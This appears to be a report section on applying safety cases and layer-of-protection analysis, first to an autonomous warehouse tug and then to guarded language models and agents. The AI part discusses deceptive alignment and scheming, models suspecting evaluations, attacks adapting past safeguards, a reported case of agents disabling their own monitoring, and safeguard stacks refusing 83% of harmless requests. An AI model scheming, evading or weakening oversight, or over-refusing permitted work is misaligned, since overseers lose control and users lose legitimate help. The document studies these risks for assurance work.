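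The numbers are only illustrative, but a real programme would have the same two problems. The limit for the switch is two failures in ten operations. A switch whose integrity was still exactly 0.75 would exceed that limit 47% of the time, so an alarm would be weak evidence that its integrity had fallen. The calculation also treats all ten operations as demands on the switch, but it counts only four cases of obscured markings, which are what create the demand. The tug's analyst could make the same mistake by dividing misses by hours driven instead of by close crossings.

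Denney and Pai also acknowledge that their software carries forward only the average of each estimate, not the uncertainty around it, and that the example covers a single set of operating conditions.

### ReSonAte and risk from moment to moment

Denney and Pai revise their estimate between journeys. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, recalculate it during the journey, because a barrier that works well in sunshine may be weak in rain. Each barrier in their bow-tie has a probability of success that depends on the current state, meaning the weather, any faults and the readings of runtime monitors. For one cause:

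accident rate = rate of cause in this state × chance that each barrier fails in this state

The researchers tested this on a simulated car. The causes were pedestrians and other vehicles in its path, and the first barrier was the learned controller's ability to slow down for them. The last barrier was radar-based automatic braking, which acted if the car still approached too fast. Monitors checked three cameras for blur and blockages and looked for images unlike the training data. The researchers estimated the learned barrier's success from 300 simulated encounters with a vehicle.

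Across 608 further simulated runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. ReSonAte's changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate did (log likelihoods of −709.8 and −740.7), even though the constant rate was set to the true average, which nobody would know beforehand. The difference is statistically convincing but modest for any single run, since the changing estimates made each outcome only about 5% more likely on average. ReSonAte predicted too many collisions when its estimate was above one a minute.

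The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, too slow to process the tug's ten images a second. In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle's estimated chance of collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster lost some of its power, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues were still validating those estimates.

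The method assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. This is more reasonable than assuming independence overall, because rain can lower the success probability of both barriers at once. But when the state is uncertain, the published formula averages the two parts separately, which loses this benefit and can underestimate the risk. Multiplying overall miss rates can cause the same error for two detectors that both miss more in the dark.

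A machine fit for use would also provide very little data compared with a car that crashes nearly every minute. A later paper from the same group, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), describes two methods of searching for dangerous simulated scenes. Of the scenes these methods chose, 83% and 92% were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for simpler methods. This was not an independent test of ReSonAte, because ReSonAte's estimate was part of the definition of "high-risk". Schneider and colleagues cite ReSonAte alongside other runtime estimators in their work on dynamic risk management, the idea behind LOPAAS.

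### A year's data from 50 tugs

Suppose the company now runs one tug in each of 50 warehouses and has copied the first warehouse's LOPA table and goal structure for all of them. The figures are illustrative. After a year, the company has logged 5,000 close crossings, at which the detectors missed 90 people. A miss rate of 1 in 100 would have given about 50. The chance of 90 or more misses at that rate is less than one in a million, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

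The number of crossings is also wrong. The table allows 10 for each tug, and the tugs averaged 100.

| Yearly figure for one tug | Original table | From the year's data |
|---|---|---|
| Close crossings | 10 | 100 |
| People the detector misses | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Strikes after a miss | 0.00001 | 0.00018 |
| Close crossings with failed main brakes | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Strikes after brake failure | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
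| Total strikes | 0.00006 | 0.00068 |

The total is nearly seven times the target of 0.0001. At that rate, the fleet as a whole would strike somebody about once in 29 years, so a year without an injury was 97% likely and is very weak evidence that the target was met.

Most of the risk comes from brake failures at close crossings. Managers would probably want to retrain the detector, but restoring its miss rate to 1 in 100 would lower the total only to 0.0006. The first warehouse also had 100 close crossings a year before it marked out its walkway, so the company should check whether the others ever marked out theirs. If walkways cut the crossings to 10 for each tug, the total would be 0.000068, within the target even with the detector's worse miss rate.

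The company has to reopen these goals:

- G5 and G6, because the crossings and the miss rate both exceed their limits.
- G17 and G18, at least one of which must be false if G6 is. Footage of the 90 people would show whether they were within the detector's written requirement.
- G3, G4 and G1, because the strike rates they claim are too low.
- G7, G11, G13 and G14, which concern people the detector has missed. If many of the 90 were crouching, the scanner and tag stop may work less well for them than the table assumes.
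- G2, if the footage reveals a cause that has no row.

Context C1 also needs correcting because it refers to "this warehouse" and there are now 50. The scanner's detection tests, braking tests and maintenance records (G8, G9, G10 and G12) can cover the first warehouse, but the other 49 need their own. At 1.8 demands a year, the scanner would also be rated under IEC 61508 by failures per hour instead of PFD.

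The company cannot determine from the logs whether G7 is true. It knows about most of the 90 people because the scanner stopped for them, so a perfect record in those cases gives little information about how often the scanner fails.

### What retraining does to old evidence

If the company retrains the detector anyway, the old miss rate and the staged encounters that support G17 apply to software it no longer uses. UL 4600 requires developers to record which version each indicator's data came from and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. The counts of crossings and of people without tags are still valid because they describe the warehouses.

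The count for a new version should start at zero, because pooling versions, as Denney and Pai's formula would, can hide a serious deterioration. If the new detector misses 10 people in its first 200 close crossings, or 5%, adding the old version's 90 misses in 5,000 gives an average of 1.9%, barely above the old 1.8%. Their taxiing example has the same weakness, since it combines tests of the original switch with results from the relaxed one.

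Retraining the detector also affects the evidence for unchanged safeguards. The claims about the scanner and tag stop concern people the detector misses, and the new detector will miss different people. The joint tests therefore need repeating, even if the new detector misses fewer people overall.

The company can replay its recordings through the new version, as BMW does, leaving out any of the 90 misses that it used for training. It should also replay crossings at which the old version succeeded, in case the new one misses some of those people. It could then run the new version in the background while the old one controls the brakes. G17 requires 598 close crossings without a miss, which would take at least six weeks to collect at 5,000 close crossings a year. Once walkways had cut the total to 500 a year, collecting them would take more than a year, and the company would have to stage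 most of the encounters.

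## Applying both methods to general-purpose AI models and agents

The tug has one job in one kind of building, whereas the same general-purpose language model may draft a contract and, working as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, change a company's database. The model's developers discover much of what it can do only after training it, so they cannot start from a complete specification or list of hazards.

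### How safety cases reached general-purpose models

Two 2024 papers, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, partly because industries such as nuclear power already used safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them. Later papers sketched arguments for particular risks, including a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyber attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to that template.

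Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work borrowed the name without enough of the method. They mainly object that developers test a finished model and argue it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument for its safety.

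The paper's own example uses GSN. The top goal is that an advanced AI system does not have a catastrophic impact in a stated setting, and the goals beneath it address two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. The argument that developers have "sufficiently controlled" this risk has three parts.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence called for |
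|---|---|---|
| Development | Training made the model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers | An X% increase in faithfulness |
| Deployment | Examining the model's internal workings showed more about how well it understands its own situation | Signs in fewer than X% of examples that it knew it was under test |
| After release | Monitoring detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy, compared with human checks |

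The other hazardous event is the model giving out information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument covers the same three stages and requires evidence on training data filtering, further training, access limits and monitoring.

Feakins and colleagues leave every percentage as X because the case is an illustration, but filling in the numbers would not complete it. If training made the reasoning 20% more faithful, a reader still wouldn't know how often it misleads or how faithful it needs to be. They also give two published definitions of deceptive alignment without choosing between them, and their list of hazardous events ends in "etc". Their structure has only a placeholder for the argument that this list is complete. The tug's structure has a similar weak point in G2, but its engineers can at least inspect the warehouse for blind corners.

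One clear advantage of the through-life approach is that some of its evidence, such as a record of what developers removed from the training data, doesn't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

### A safety case with no right answers

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence instead of GSN. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that arguments of the form "no worse than the existing system" often left unstated whether anyone had shown the existing system to be safe. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring in use. The paper offers four reusable patterns, one each for hazards that emerge only in testing, tasks with no right answer, frequent updates and risk thresholds.

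Lee and colleagues apply the second pattern to a government pilot in which the model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. The claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The required evidence includes a controlled comparison, a statistical analysis and expert reviews. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a person paired with the model. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

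That conclusion is too strong. On 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. The paper's definition of risk also includes fairness, security and privacy, but it gives figures only for inconsistency. Consistency also does not show that the scores are right, because a person and a model can agree when both favour a bidder for the same bad reason.

Two of the paper's argument types resemble LOPA. In a "barrier" argument, the author claims that several independent safeguards exist, but asserts their independence when it ought to be supported. In a "layered" argument, the author claims that each layer meets its own acceptance criteria and that the layers together make the system safe. One example has four layers: policy, testing, access control and monitoring. A policy or a completed test cannot stop an event once it has begun, so at most two of the four could pass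 HSE's tests for a protection layer. The argument also omits how often the layers fail together.

### A first calculation for a guarded assistant

AI developers use LOPA's vocabulary more than its arithmetic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers combining mitigations as "complementary layers of protection" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and multiplies miss rates across four layers to work this out.

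Nobody appears to have published a full LOPA of a guarded language model, with initiating events, a target and a reason for each figure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) comes fairly close. It gives the three layers around a caregiver robot probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 of working. The figures are illustrative, and the 0.90 applies only if nobody is attacking the robot.

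Here is what a simple LOPA might look like, again with illustrative figures. Each year, 1,000 people ask an online assistant for help with a serious crime. Its developer has trained it to refuse. One filter checks what users type, another checks what the model writes, and staff review suspicious conversations. If each of the four safeguards has a PFD of 0.1, the result is:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful answers a year

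The human reviewers should be the first safeguard to lose credit in the analysis. If they see only conversations that a filter has flagged, they never see the ones both filters missed. By the time they read a flagged conversation, the user may already have the answer. Reviewers who had to approve an agent's actions in advance would more plausibly count as a protection layer.

Refusal training can count as a protection layer here because the user's request is the initiating event. When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, its own behaviour is the initiating event, so crediting its training as a layer would count that training twice, as with the tug's detector.

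### How often somebody attacks

Attacks, unlike valve failures, can become more frequent when someone would profit from them. An attacker who fails can try again, so the number of demands depends partly on how well the safeguards work. News of one success may also attract other attackers, which makes last year's number of demands a poor guide to next year's.

Casual misuse is easier to count, because a service with millions of users can collect far more data on it than a fuel depot can on overfills. But the count leaves out the attempts that the service doesn't notice, which matter most.

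An analyst can assume that a determined attacker will attack and estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, given a stated level of skill and time. This probability can help a team choose between safeguards, but the team cannot compare it with a LOPA target, which is a yearly frequency. Multiplying the probability by a guess at how many such attackers will appear each year, much as *Cyber LOPA* did for its reactor, gives a yearly frequency, but it is only as reliable as the guess.

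### Failure probabilities when attackers adapt

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. With no safeguard, the first type of attack succeeded 74% of the time. The best safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3%. Against a second type of attack, which used a thirtieth of the search effort, the same safeguard let through 19%. An analyst who had entered 0.03 for this safeguard in a LOPA table would have underestimated the second attack's success rate by a factor of about six.

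Another safeguard scored 0.93 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet it blocked none of the attacks. The two models under attack were small and old, so these figures do not carry over to current products, but they show that an ordinary test score may be a poor predictor of PFD under attack.

A safeguard's PFD can also depend on the model it is used with. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates control rooms run by language-model agents. Adding the same set of guardrails cut the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points with one model and raised it by 9.8 points with another.

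The tug's team could show a PFD of 0.01 by staging 299 encounters without a miss, provided the encounters resembled real ones. An attacker looks for requests unlike those in the tests, so a test run without a miss is weaker evidence about future attacks.

Tests of the model's own conduct are also weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. In a LOPA, that would look like a tenfold risk reduction. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one recent model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, but if it did, only about 12 of 299 clean tests would be informative.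 Twelve clean tests can show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, at 95% confidence, which is far above the low percentage needed for the argument about deceptive alignment.

### Shared errors between language models

The filters around a model are often language models themselves, and may share its base model or much of its training data. Several experiments have measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

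In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about one question in 25,000, so they failed together roughly 1,300 times as often as expected. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. Some of the 51 questions may have had no clear answer, since an answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of the majority of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed among themselves.

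Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

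Using a checker from a different company may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on the same true and false claims, reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered more than who made it. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to have more similar errors, so a better checker may catch more mistakes while still missing many of those that remain.

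An analyst who measures the correlation between each pair of models can still underestimate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, but the excess suggests a cause that affects every model at once.

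A theorem in *SAGE* (2026) shows why more layers do not cure this. Suppose 1 harmful request in 100 is of a kind that no filter recognises, and that four filters, each with a PFD of 0.1, fail independently on the rest:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = about 0.0101

That is a hundred times the 0.0001 that multiplication gives, and a fifth filter would hardly change it.

Most of these experiments measured wrong answers, and missed attacks might overlap more or less than wrong answers do. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards and found that, wherever their data were precise enough to tell, attacks got through the whole set more often than predicted from the safeguards' separate failure rates. They could not show that particular pairs of safeguards shared a weakness, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered. In a LOPA, that difference in difficulty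 is still a common cause. The full set also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate refusal rates.

An agent may also interfere with its own safeguards. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The monitor should get no credit as a protection layer against such an agent, just as a tank's alarm should get none when the gauge it relies on has failed.

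The invented assistant shows how much these problems can change a result. The table treats repeated attempts as independent.

| Cumulative change | People who get a harmful answer each year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| No credit for human review | 1 |
| The output filter misses half of what the input filter misses | 5 |
| Each person tries ten times | 49 |
| Attackers adapt, so the input filter misses 60% | 263 |

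The estimate would range from about 25 people, assuming five tries each and no adaptation, to about 600, assuming 30 tries each and adaptation. That range is too wide to determine whether the assistant meets a target.

### Consequences without a limit

Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. The LOPA target would then be zero, which no set of safeguards can meet.

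It is hard to see how the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle would ease the problem, although this has been suggested. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, so the company could never stop adding safeguards.

Assuming a catastrophe of limited size does not make the calculation meaningful either. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Even for an event that kills 11 to 50 people, HSE's "broadly acceptable" threshold is a thousand times lower than the frequency below which Bridges and colleagues think calculated values lose their meaning.

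LOPA is more likely to work for a smaller event. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and the bank blocks any payment over £500 and more than 20 payments a day. The agent can lose at most £10,000 a day, however badly it behaves, as long as it cannot change the bank's limits. If the event is an honest mistake, the company can estimate its frequency from thousands of past payments. The company could then credit a conventional check that the payee is on an approved list as a protection layer.

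### Useful discipline or misleading numbers

Both methods are worth using because they make people ask questions they might otherwise skip. Listing who reviews what showed, before anyone calculated anything, that the assistant's human reviewers were not a separate layer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues for analysing hazards across the whole system as well as testing the model, because routine operation can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. A team can record that independence as a claim in a goal structure and check it again later.

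Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. His concern is close to Leveson's about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection to the method, but a figure like 0.1 harmful answers a year would still mislead readers.

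Borrowing SILs could mislead in the same way. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the safety levels that AI developers set for themselves. But a SIL specifies how reliable a safeguard must be, while the developers' levels mainly define which capabilities require stronger safeguards. A company could therefore follow its own policy exactly without knowing the PFD of any safeguard.

Some engineering strategies work without probability estimates. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects examples from other fields, such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage cannot spread, and designing it to fail safely. The bank's payment limit is a strategy of this kind.

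For deliberate misuse, a team would do better to fill in the LOPA table with written reasons and leave the last column blank. The team would still have to state what starts each event, what could stop it and what the safeguards have in common. The last column is worth calculating for events like the agent's mistaken payments, where nobody is attacking, there is a long history of records and something other than the model limits the loss.
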